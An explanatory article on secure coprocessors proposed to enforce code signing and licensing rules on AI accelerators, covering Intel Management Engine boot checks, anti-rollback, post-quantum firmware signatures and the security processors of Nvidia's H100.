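# Secure coprocessors that enforce code signing and usage policy on AI chips, and the precedent of the Intel Management Engine

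## What a secure coprocessor is and why one is proposed for AI chips

A secure coprocessor is a small processor, separate from a larger chip and with its own memory and keys, that makes security decisions for that chip. Phones, laptops and servers have had them for years. Most check that a device starts with approved code and protect cryptographic keys from thieves and malicious software. Since 2024, several proposals from AI governance researchers would have secure coprocessors on the chips that train and run large AI models also enforce rules on what owners may do with those chips.

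These proposals address a problem older than the current interest in AI. A computer's owner normally controls its software, and can delete a program, rewrite it or feed it false information. A rule that the owner may want to break must therefore be enforced by something outside that software. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998), which drew on work at IBM, describes the general case of an application that has to run on distant devices held by people who would benefit from subverting it. One example is electronic cash. If a customer's wallet is an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, the customer can raise the stored balance at will, in effect counterfeiting money. The paper proposes keeping the wallet's key and balance inside a sealed device that continues to run its software correctly even under physical attack.

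An AI chip under an export rule is in much the same position as the wallet. These chips are accelerators, which specialise in the huge volumes of arithmetic that AI models need, and data centres link thousands of them together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why governance might target this hardware rather than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object that its holder can keep from others. A few companies dominate the supply chain. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect little else.

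The United States already restricts exports of these chips, but its controls are hard to enforce after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a smuggler reportedly got 2,400 of them into China. A Malaysian front company bought the chips through a middleman, ran them in a nearby data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them on. No widely deployed technology at the time could stop the new holder from using them. Software alone looks like a poor solution. According to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, purely cryptographic proofs about a computation still require far too much computing power for AI workloads, and monitoring that isn't secured by hardware leaves many cheap ways to tamper.

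### Firmware, signatures and roots of trust

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its hardware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as stored in non-volatile memory, where it survives a loss of power. Some devices instead load their firmware from a host computer at start-up. An accelerator typically runs several pieces of firmware on different components, and whoever controls them can influence the chip's behaviour in ways that no ordinary program can override.

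A hash is a short string of fixed length that identifies a file. A public formula computes it from the file, which can be any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and for the formulas in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A public-key signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to sign the hash of a file. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly that file. Code signing applies this method to code. It suits chips well because a chip needs only the public key to check a signature, and an attacker who extracts that key from the chip still cannot sign anything with it.

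An attacker who could replace that public key could make the chip accept anything. Manufacturers prevent this by storing the key, or a hash of it, in fuses, which are one-time programmable bits on the chip. Once a fuse is set, software cannot reset it. Fuses also hold permanent settings and counters that can only go up.

The root of trust is the unchangeable hardware, code and keys from which every later security check starts. It is needed because a program that checks firmware could itself be forged, as could the program that checked it, so the checks must start from something that cannot be changed. Secure boot starts from the root, and each stage of start-up verifies the next before running it.

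Attestation reports the result to someone outside the machine, in a signed statement by the device about its identity and the firmware it is running. Typically the outside party sends a fresh random number, and the device signs that number together with the hash of its firmware, using a key that the manufacturer has vouched for. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. Smith and Weingart insisted that the statement cover the software as well as the device, because a genuine, unopened device running a doctored wallet program could create money as freely as a fake device.

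### What is inside, and what isolation means

Apple documents the parts of its own security processor in some detail. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a subsystem that shares a piece of silicon with the main processor of an iPhone, an iPad or a recent Mac and yet works separately from it. Its parts, with small variations, recur in most secure coprocessors:

- A processor core that runs nothing else. Some attacks work by running malicious software on the same core as the target and watching for traces such as timing, and a dedicated core removes that opportunity.
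- Protected memory. The Secure Enclave encrypts what it writes to memory and adds a tag that reveals alterations. If a tag fails to match, the enclave stops accepting requests until the system restarts.
- A boot ROM, meaning start-up code that the factory fixes permanently in the chip. This is the core of the root of trust.
- A key store. Each device has a unique key in its fuses, which the enclave generates internally during manufacture so that Apple never sees it. Software can ask for data to go through encryption with this key but cannot read the key out.
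- A source of random numbers, for making new keys that nobody can guess.
- Monitors for voltage and clock speed. Pushing a circuit outside its normal range can make it skip a security check, so the enclave halts when the monitors detect this.

A coprocessor that enforces expiring permissions also needs a trustworthy real-time clock, since an owner who can turn the clock back can keep using an old permission indefinitely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists such a clock as a requirement for AI chips, and IBM's design had one in the 1990s.

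Isolation means that the main chip can send the coprocessor requests and receive answers, but cannot read its memory and keys or change its code. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) describes a plug-in card for host computers with an internal data path that the host could not access, inside a package that erased the card's secrets on signs of penetration, radiation, or abnormal temperature or voltage. This separation is meant to hold even when the main system is compromised. Apple, for example, designed its enclave to protect user data even after an attacker has taken over the core of the phone's operating system.

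This kind of separation protects the coprocessor from the main chip, but enforcing a usage rule also requires the coprocessor to have power over the main chip. A coprocessor can keep its keys safe while the owner runs any computation on the accelerator beside it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that set out an early version of the design Petrie and Aarne later developed, therefore treats it as essential that nobody can bypass the coprocessor's check without leaving the device permanently inoperable. This requirement is much harder to meet than any placed on a phone's security chip. One way to meet it, according to the memo, is to route the accelerator's instructions through the coprocessor before they can load.

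### Devices that already work this way

IBM began work on secure coprocessors in the 1980s with a project called Abyss, which aimed to stop software piracy, so the device was meant from the start to restrict its own user. The most common descendant today is the trusted platform module (TPM) found in ordinary PCs, which Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* describes as a low-cost processor that creates, stores and uses cryptographic keys. Some video games use it to detect cheating. Google uses related hardware to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and Apple uses it to block unauthorised applications on the iPhone.

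CNAS cites these examples as evidence that the approach works at scale, and contrasts them with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to private data. The examples are encouraging on cost and reliability. They are weaker evidence that a coprocessor can enforce rules against its owner, because in most of them the owner wants it to succeed. A phone's user wants thieves to be kept out, and Google is checking its own machines. Blocking game cheats and unauthorised apps is a closer match, since some owners want to get around the coprocessor, but they have much less to gain than the owner of a data centre full of accelerators.

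### The CNAS proposal

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made the best-known case for putting such a device on AI hardware in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence (a signed, expiring permission to compute). If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

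The proposal's near-term purpose was to enforce export controls. A regulator or manufacturer could decline to renew the licence of a chip found with a forbidden user, or of one whose owner refused a legally required check. If researchers found a flaw in the chip's security, the firmware condition would force owners to install the fix, since an unpatched chip would stop working. In the longer term, the module could help developers prove facts about their work, such as that they had reported every training run above a legal threshold, and could support international agreements on large-scale AI. The proposal would confine the mechanism mainly to data-centre chips. It would also require a way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where tampering is a concern.

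By their account, AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia were already selling chips with many of the necessary features, and the main gap was resistance to physical tampering. They estimated that leading firms could close it with 18 months to 4 years of dedicated work. In the meantime, they suggested using firmware updates to put an early form of licence on exports to risky destinations. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, thought existing chips with common security features could support licensing within a year, but would remain open to physical attack.

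These figures are for when a design could be ready, but it would have little effect until data centres were full of chips that include it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start in earnest. That includes 1 to 4 years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs, which they describe as a rough estimate, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use.

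*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the enforcement in multiple security blocks instead of one module, so an attacker would have no single check to defeat. The blocks would be embedded in the chip itself and made from standard circuit components.

### The Intel Management Engine as a precedent

The Intel Management Engine is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of a powerful, separate processor inside other people's computers. Intel has built this coprocessor into nearly all its chipsets since 2008 to start, secure and remotely manage computers independently of the operating system. Intel's 2019 slides for the Black Hat security conference, *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, show a 486-class processor, a design from the late 1980s, with about 1.5 megabytes of isolated memory and a ROM as its root of trust.

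Petrie and Aarne discuss the Intel Management Engine while looking for existing processors that could do at least part of the job in their proposed scheme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). FlexHEG would pair each accelerator with a guarantee processor, an auditable coprocessor that checks and enforces rules. They call the Management Engine related because it ships on many Intel processors and already handles anti-theft functions and capability licensing, which governs the features a chip makes available. They also note that it is closed-source and obfuscated. This nearly disqualifies it for FlexHEG, which depends on mutually distrustful parties, possibly rival states, being able to verify for themselves that the processor has no back door.

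### Three adversaries

How good any of these devices has to be depends on who is trying to beat it. Three cases need separating:

- A remote attacker never touches the hardware. This attacker looks for firmware flaws over a network or through software on the machine, or steals the keys that authorise updates and licences.
- An owner who tampers secretly has the chip in hand and may open it, but loses if anyone finds out.
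- An owner who tampers openly has the same access and no longer cares about discovery. A state that has decided to abandon a treaty is the standard example.

Aarne, Fist and Withers similarly distinguish covertly from openly adversarial settings, and Petrie and Aarne describe what chip owners could do in each. A company cheating on domestic rules would risk exposure by whistleblowers, so it would probably involve few employees and tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. Even so, dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception over emissions tests. A state working in secret might assign hundreds of specialists, while one working openly might assign thousands and use any attack they found on all its chips.

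Against secret tampering, a tamper-evident enclosure, which keeps lasting traces of interference, may be enough if inspectors check it. An owner who tampers openly will ignore the traces, so only a tamper-responsive device, which erases its keys or disables itself, offers much protection. The defence needed also depends on how many devices an attacker has to break. A thief after the weights of a valuable model may need to break only one, whereas an owner evading a licensing rule may need to break thousands or millions. An attack that takes a laboratory a week per chip would therefore be disastrous for protecting the weights but perhaps tolerable for enforcing the licensing rule.

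Remote attackers who steal the regulator's keys or find the right flaw can also use the coprocessor to stop an honest owner's accelerator. Petrie and Aarne count this kind of sabotage, particularly by states, among the risks of their own design.

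## How a signature check keeps unapproved firmware from running

A secure coprocessor enforces only the rules written into its firmware, so an obvious way to defeat one is to replace the firmware. This is often easy to attempt. On a PC with an Intel Management Engine, for example, the firmware is stored in a flash memory chip outside the engine, and someone with physical access to the machine can rewrite that chip. Secure boot works even if the stored copy has been altered, because the coprocessor checks the copy each time it starts and refuses to run it without a valid signature from the right company.

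*Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security Technical White Paper* (Gehler, Hasarfaty et al., 2022) describes in some detail how Intel's engine checks firmware signatures. It covers versions 14 to 16 of the CSME, as Intel now calls the Management Engine. Intel staff wrote the paper, and much of it concerns what the design should achieve. Signature checks in some management engines have failed, as a later section describes.

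### The steps, and what happens when one fails

Designs differ, and Nvidia's accelerators have their own boot order, but a typical secure coprocessor starts up roughly like this:

1. The coprocessor comes out of reset while the main processor waits. Its first instructions come from the boot ROM. Nothing checks the ROM, so an error there undermines every later step.
2. The ROM copies the first piece of firmware into the coprocessor's private memory, so that nobody can swap the code between the check and the moment it runs. With the code comes a manifest, a header containing the signer's public key, the signature, a security version number and hashes of the code. The ROM hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash stored permanently on the chip. If the two differ, the key is not the approved one and the boot stops.
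3. The ROM uses the key to verify the signature. If anyone has changed even one bit of what the signature covers, verification fails and the boot stops.
4. The ROM compares the security version number with a minimum stored in fuses. If the number is too low, the firmware is genuine but outdated, and the ROM refuses to run it.
5. The ROM hands control to the verified code, which checks the next piece in the same way. A failure here leaves designers more choice, because some trusted firmware is already running. The device can halt, load a backup copy or carry on without the failed component.
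6. The coprocessor lets the main processor start. If an essential check has failed, this never happens, and the owner has a machine that does not work.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes specifications for data-centre hardware, requires the core of this sequence, an unchangeable first stage that authenticates the changeable code after it. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, the boot fails if the key hashes don't match, according to CHIPS Alliance documentation. Intel's paper specifies an outcome only for outdated firmware, in which case the engine prevents the system from booting.

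A failed signature check stops the boot, even if the cause is only a corrupted file. Intel therefore made its update process fault-tolerant, so that an interrupted update should not leave the machine unable to start.

### Intel's boot chain

The CSME ROM permanently stores the hash of Intel's public signing key, and the firmware manifest contains the key itself. Fuses that Intel sets in the factory hold a mask, a pattern of bits that identifies the active signing key to the ROM. Another factory fuse permanently prevents the ROM from being bypassed.

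In version 15, the signature uses RSA, a long-established public-key method, with a 3,072-bit key and the hash function SHA-384. An RSA public key contains a very large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. Intel encodes the hash of the signed data as a number *m*, then uses a private exponent *d* to compute the signature:

*s* = *m*^*d* mod *N*

Here "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. The ROM computes *s*^*e* mod *N*, which gives back *m*, and checks that *m* matches the hash it computed itself. Anyone can run this check, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to forge *s* without the factors of *N*. Version 14 used a 2,048-bit key and SHA-256.

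Intel keeps the private keys at a secured facility in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. Each major generation of the engine gets new keys. Someone who stole one could therefore sign firmware for only one generation, though every machine of that generation would accept it.

If the manifest passes, the ROM runs a small bootloader called the ROM Boot Extension, which Intel can update. The Boot Extension loads a firmware patch for the power-management controller before the main processor comes out of reset, and the system cannot boot without a proper patch. This gives the engine the kind of control over the main processor that enforcing a usage rule would require, although here the engine uses it only to start the machine.

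Next, the Boot Extension checks and starts the core of the engine's own small operating system. A component called the process manager then loads the drivers, services and applications. A single signature covers all of this code. The manifest that the ROM has already verified protects the Boot Extension and the process manager, and Intel embeds the hashes of the later modules in one or the other. Changing any module would change its hash, so the check would fail.

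The engine takes a shortcut on later starts. The first time it runs new firmware, it uses a secret key to compute an integrity check value for each 4-kilobyte page of code, and saves these values in encrypted form. At the next start, it checks the applications against the saved values. A firmware update or a failed integrity check invalidates them.

A feature called Boot Guard can extend the chain to the BIOS, the computer's main start-up firmware. The computer's manufacturer burns the hash of its own public key into fuses and signs the first block of the BIOS. *Intel® Boot Guard* describes how an Intel module, running from protected memory, then verifies that block. Manufacturers have to set up and enable the feature, so a PC can check its management engine's firmware without checking its BIOS.

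Debug ports need their own protection because they let engineers look inside a running chip, which could expose its secrets. According to Intel's Black Hat slides, opening the engine's debug port makes the keys in the fuses and the secrets in flash unavailable and zeroes the engine's memory.

### Keeping old firmware out

A firmware signature normally has no expiry date. If Intel signs a release in March and fixes a serious flaw in June, the March release still passes the signature check, so an attacker can reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

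Intel has two defenses against downgrades to older firmware. The engine's firmware can refuse downgrades that arrive through the normal update route, which stops an attacker who has taken over the operating system but not one who writes the old release directly to the flash chip. To block direct writes of this kind, new firmware burns its security version number into fuses. At the next start, the engine compares the number in the manifest with the number in the fuses and blocks anything lower. The attacker cannot raise the number in the manifest without breaking the signature.

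Intel introduced the fuse check in version 12 but left computer manufacturers to manage it, so it only protects machines if they enable it. Up to version 14, the Boot Extension did the checking, which was awkward because the Boot Extension is itself part of the firmware that an attacker might roll back. The ROM has done the check since version 15.

Fuse-based anti-rollback can also leave honest owners stuck with a faulty update. If the update raises the minimum allowed version, they cannot return to the previous release and have to wait for a new one.

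The engine's second defence is to tie its secrets to the firmware version. Each chip has a unique secret, the chipset key, from which the ROM derives the keys that firmware uses to encrypt stored data and prove its identity. The ROM includes the firmware's security version number in this calculation, so firmware with a different number gets different keys. The ROM then erases the chipset key from working memory before any updatable firmware runs.

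This creates a difficulty after a legitimate update, because the new firmware needs to read data that the old firmware encrypted. Version 16 solves it by applying a one-way function repeatedly. Such a function is easy to compute forwards and impractical to reverse. If *F* is the function, *S* is the starting secret and *n* is the security version number, which can run from 1 to 64, the key is:

*K*ₙ = *F* applied to *S* (65 − *n*) times

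| Security version | Rounds of *F* | Versions whose keys the firmware can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 63 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 62 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 61 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

For example, firmware at security version 3 receives a key that has gone through 62 rounds. One more round produces the key for version 2, and another produces the key for version 1. The key for version 4 has gone through only 61 rounds, so getting it would require running *F* backwards. Firmware can therefore read data from older versions but not from newer ones.

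Version-bound keys are useful even where the manufacturer has not enabled the fuse check, because an attacker may get old firmware to start, but it will lack the keys to anything the newer firmware stored. The keys also help outsiders tell old firmware from new. In version 15 and later of the engine, the ROM issues a new private key and certificate when the security version rises, and the engine's applications use these to prove that they are genuine. On older engines, Intel's servers supplied the replacement credentials over the internet, and Intel later revoked the old ones. Film and music services could then stop streaming to machines whose owners had not updated.

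The firmware check that CNAS proposed for AI chips could rely on version-bound keys in the same way.

### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot blocks code that fails a check. Devices often pair it with measured boot, which only records what code they loaded, by hashing each piece before it runs. Someone else then decides whether that code is acceptable.

The record must survive an attempt by later firmware to alter it. Measured boot therefore keeps it in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If *R* is the register's current value and *h* is the hash of the next piece of code, the device computes:

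*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), *h*)

*H* is a hash function applied to the two values joined together. The final value depends on every piece of code loaded and on the loading order. Malicious firmware that loads third can add to the register, but it cannot remove its own entry, and it has no practical way to find an addition that would produce the value of a clean start.

In Intel's engine, the ROM records the first entry, which contains the hash of the Boot Extension's manifest and its security version. The hardware has enforced the extend-only rule since version 15. The BIOS later copies the result into the computer's trusted platform module, which can report it through attestation.

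Measured boot can catch firmware that secure boot lets through. Suppose Intel has signed two releases with the same security version number, and one contains a flaw found last week. Secure boot accepts both, but a remote checker that knows the hash of each release can tell which one a machine is running and refuse to deal with machines running the flawed one. An owner who needs nothing from the checker can ignore the refusal, which is why the proposals for AI chips combine attestation with a licence that the chip needs to compute.

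### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. The proof of who approved it depends on the signer keeping the key safe, because code signed with a stolen key passes the same check as approved code.

Signed firmware can still contain flaws. Gehler and colleagues concede that avoiding bugs is "quite difficult, if not impossible". Flawed firmware with a valid signature passes every check at start-up, and an attacker can then exploit the flaw while the firmware is running, without changing the stored copy. Intel has added several defences, separate from the signature check, that make flaws harder to exploit at that point. For example, version 16 checks the size of the destination before copying data into memory, which blocks a common way of overwriting neighbouring data.

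A signature also provides no information about the signer's intentions. If a manufacturer writes a back door into its firmware, or a government orders it to, the coprocessor will verify and run the result like any other release. The owner of an AI chip under a licensing rule would therefore have to trust whoever holds the signing key, since code signing by itself gives the owner no way to check on them. This is a serious problem for agreements between rival states, because neither would want the other to hold the key alone.

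### Verification that nobody can patch

Mistakes in the boot ROM are very serious because nobody can change it. Intel's ROM has no patching mechanism once the chip design goes to the factory, so an error in the code that verifies signatures stays in every chip of that design. Updatable firmware can sometimes work around a fault, but not if the fault lets an attacker's firmware start instead.

A patchable ROM would only move the root of trust to whatever decides which patches to accept, but designers can build in spare keys instead. The Open Compute Project requires secure boot designs to allow for revoking or rotating the verification key. In an earlier Caliptra specification from the CHIPS Alliance, a hash stored in fuses covers 36 manufacturer keys, and the newer ROM reads separate revocation fuses for each type of key. The manufacturer can retire a compromised key and sign with another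 that the chip already recognises.

Spare keys don't help if the signature algorithm itself is broken. NIST defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, while systems stay secure and keep running. A ROM that can verify only RSA signatures has almost no cryptographic agility.

### Preparing firmware signatures for quantum computers

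A large enough quantum computer could factor *N* and work out Intel's private key from the public key, which every copy of the firmware contains. The computer's owner could then sign anything, and every engine that trusted the key would accept it. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later". Intel's move to 3,072-bit keys followed US government guidance for the transition period. Longer RSA keys are much harder for ordinary computers to break, but they add comparatively little work for a quantum computer.

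The same web page quotes an NSA official saying that quantum-resistant algorithms can often run on existing hardware. That is true of much ordinary software, but roots of trust are an exception. In December 2026 the NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that buyers who neglect them could face costly hardware replacement. It also said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat.

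ML-DSA, a signature standard that NIST finalised in 2024, is one candidate to replace RSA. Some systems already use it to sign software (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes it more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit.

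In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits such structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this does not break ML-DSA. The algorithm's advantage appears only as the degree of each structured component, *n*, grows very large. ML-DSA fixes *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding more components. Even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

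This is reassuring for most users. Ryan advises those already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, but to prepare for a change of key size or algorithm in case the standards bodies call for one. A chip with ML-DSA fixed in its ROM cannot change either one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. It is uncertain whether they will ever threaten ML-DSA in practice, but a ROM designer has to decide now and cannot change the choice while the chip is in use.

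Hash-based signatures are a more conservative choice because they rely only on hash functions, which secure boot needs anyway, and the lattice results do not apply to them. In the simplest kind, the signer generates two secret random numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can then hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes.

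Each such key is safe to use only once, because a second signature reveals more of the secret numbers and may let an attacker combine them into a forgery. LMS and XMSS, two hash-based schemes that NIST has approved, allow more signatures by joining many one-time keys in a tree of hashes with a single short public key at the top. A tree of height *h* allows 2^*h* signatures. The signer must keep a reliable count of the keys already used. Restoring an old backup of the signing system could reset that count and lead the signer to reuse a key, which could let an attacker forge a signature.

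This would be a nuisance for a web server that signs thousands of times an hour, but it is easier for a manufacturer that signs a modest number of firmware releases in a controlled place. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) uses LMS partly because the signer's count corresponds naturally to the update's version number. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) also describes hash-based schemes as well suited to secure boot and firmware signing. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, doesn't require the signer to keep count, but its signatures are larger.

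The sizes below come from the 2021 paper and *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026), except for RSA, whose signatures are as long as the key. The comparison is approximate because the security levels are not identical.

| Scheme | What its security rests on | Signature size | Must the signer track used keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit | Factoring | 384 bytes | No |
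| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 2,420 bytes | No |
| LMS | Hash functions | 4,756 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, lowest level | Hash functions | 7,856 to 17,088 bytes | No |

Even the largest of these is small compared with firmware of hundreds of kilobytes or more. Size matters less for firmware than for web traffic. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publications list includes an April 2026 draft of extra SLH-DSA settings for signers who need only a limited number of signatures.

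Designers can also require two signatures of different kinds. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages these hybrids because an attacker has to break both signatures. Bernstein (2026) argues for pairing ML-DSA with an older elliptic-curve signature, mainly because new software tends to contain flaws. The paper estimates that even years after the first quantum attack, flaws in ML-DSA software will have put far more keys at risk than quantum computers will have. The argument is especially strong for a ROM, because nobody can fix its software afterwards. Caliptra's newer ROM already pairs an elliptic-curve key with either an LMS key or an ML-DSA key.

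How urgent this is for AI chips depends on how long they stay in use. New commercial equipment for US national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and the NSA (2026) expects older systems that cannot do so to be gone by 2030. Commercial accelerators have a shorter working life than much military equipment. If Petrie and Aarne are right that old chips take up to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, an accelerator sold today with only an RSA check would be out of frontier use by about the end of 2030. But it could still compute after that, and any licensing rule that still covered it would depend on a signature method that nobody could replace.

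## The security processors in current AI accelerators

Nvidia's data-centre accelerators already contain several small processors that check signed firmware, use keys burned into the chip and report on the chip's state. Nvidia has explained them only in outline, and the most detailed account comes mainly from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs how these processors work in the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

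Much of this hardware supports confidential computing, which Nvidia brought to its GPUs with Hopper. A company that rents computing power in the cloud usually gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The hypervisor, the program that divides a server among virtual machines, can ordinarily read everything inside them, and so can the cloud company's administrators. Confidential computing encrypts and isolates a virtual machine to keep them out. Intel and AMD had already built this into their main processors, and Nvidia extended the protection to the GPU and to the PCIe connection that carries data between the GPU and the main processor.

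### How the researchers studied it

Nvidia publishes the source code of its main driver, which lets an operating system control the GPU, and of a second driver, which manages memory shared with the main processor. Gu and colleagues added code to both drivers to record their communication with each security processor. CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which users' programs run, is mostly closed-source, so the researchers replaced the libraries it calls with modified versions and observed the calls. They then compared their observations with Nvidia's white papers, talks and patents.

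The researchers' server had eight H100s, but they gave only one to a confidential virtual machine because their system did not yet support more. The GPU's firmware is also closed, so they inferred much of what they conclude about it from the messages that go in and out.

### Four processors

The external root of trust is a separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which only some boards have. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2) are on the H100 itself.

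| Processor | What it verifies | What it holds | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| External root of trust | The FSP's firmware | The board's flash memory | Updates to that memory |
| FSP | Its own firmware, then the first code for the GSP | The boot ROM where the on-chip checks begin | Whether the GSP starts, and stored settings such as confidential mode |
| GSP | Its main firmware, and messages from the driver | Keys for those messages | Initialisation and resource management for the GPU |
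| SEC2 | Commands and data that drivers send to it | Keys for those commands and, according to Nvidia's patents, the device's identity key | Protected memory, the switch into confidential mode, and the wiping of memory |

Two of these processors check the same firmware. An Nvidia engineer explained in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, that the external chip controls the flash memory and authorises updates to it, so it makes sense for that chip to check the contents too. It can also attest to those contents through a separate management channel.

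The GPU also has copy engines, which decrypt data as it enters and encrypt data as it leaves. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and Gu and colleagues could not find out why.

### The order of start-up

With confidential mode on, an H100 starts roughly like this:

1. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, independently of the server's main processor, and checks the same firmware again.
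3. Nvidia's driver places two firmware images for the GSP in the server's ordinary memory. It sends the FSP the location of the first image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies that image, verifies the signature and lets the code run.
5. This code copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's own memory, verifies it and starts it.
6. The GSP starts SEC2.
7. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2 and 32 belong to the copy engines.
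8. Software in the customer's virtual machine requests an attestation report and checks it. Only then can CUDA programs run.

Step 6 rests on the forum thread, because the handover happens inside the chip where the researchers could not watch it.

Unlike Intel's management engine, which reads its firmware from a flash chip, the GSP receives its firmware from the host at start-up. Nvidia usually ships that firmware with the driver, so it can fix a flaw by releasing a new driver. But the server's owner decides which driver to install, and could keep using an old release unless the GPU rejects outdated firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode is meant to resist, but does not describe the mechanism.

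*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the algorithms used in step 3. The message contains a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and an RSA signature. Since the driver supplies the public key, the FSP must have some way to confirm that the key is Nvidia's. Intel's engine uses a stored hash for this, but the documentation does not describe the FSP's method.

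Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, use the same message format, so at this step both depend on an RSA signature, which a large quantum computer could forge. Nvidia may be able to replace the check by updating the FSP's firmware, but that would not help if the FSP's boot ROM also relies on RSA alone.

### Closing the registers and the memory

Registers are small storage locations through which software controls a device. Normally, a server administrator can read and change the GPU's registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses called BAR0, and can reach the GPU's memory in a similar way. Confidential mode blocks most of this access. The mode takes effect only after the GPU resets, when the firmware sets up the protections during boot.

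Gu and colleagues measured how much of the register window confidential mode blocks. Their program simulated a hostile administrator by reading the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | Not given; about 12% by subtraction | 99.78% |
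| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of addresses returning a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, but the scan only read the registers, so it did not test which ones the host could still write to. A zero could also mean either that the firewall blocked the read or that no register exists at that address. Nvidia says the host needs a few registers to manage the GPU, but it has not published what the 1,042 exposed ones do, and the researchers want it to.

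A second firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a computing unit has used protected memory, the hardware stops it from reaching any unprotected memory, so a program cannot copy secrets there. Data leaving the region has to go through an engine that encrypts it. A small unprotected area remains for exchanging encrypted data with the host.

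Confidential mode also limits the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor on the server board that lets operators manage the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the BMC can still monitor the card's health but cannot access the customer's data. The mode disables the GPU's debug port.

### How a GPU proves what it is

Each H100 leaves the factory with its own identity key in fuses and a matching certificate from Nvidia. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware should therefore produce a different key, as with the version-bound keys in Intel's Management Engine. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which then signs the attestation reports.

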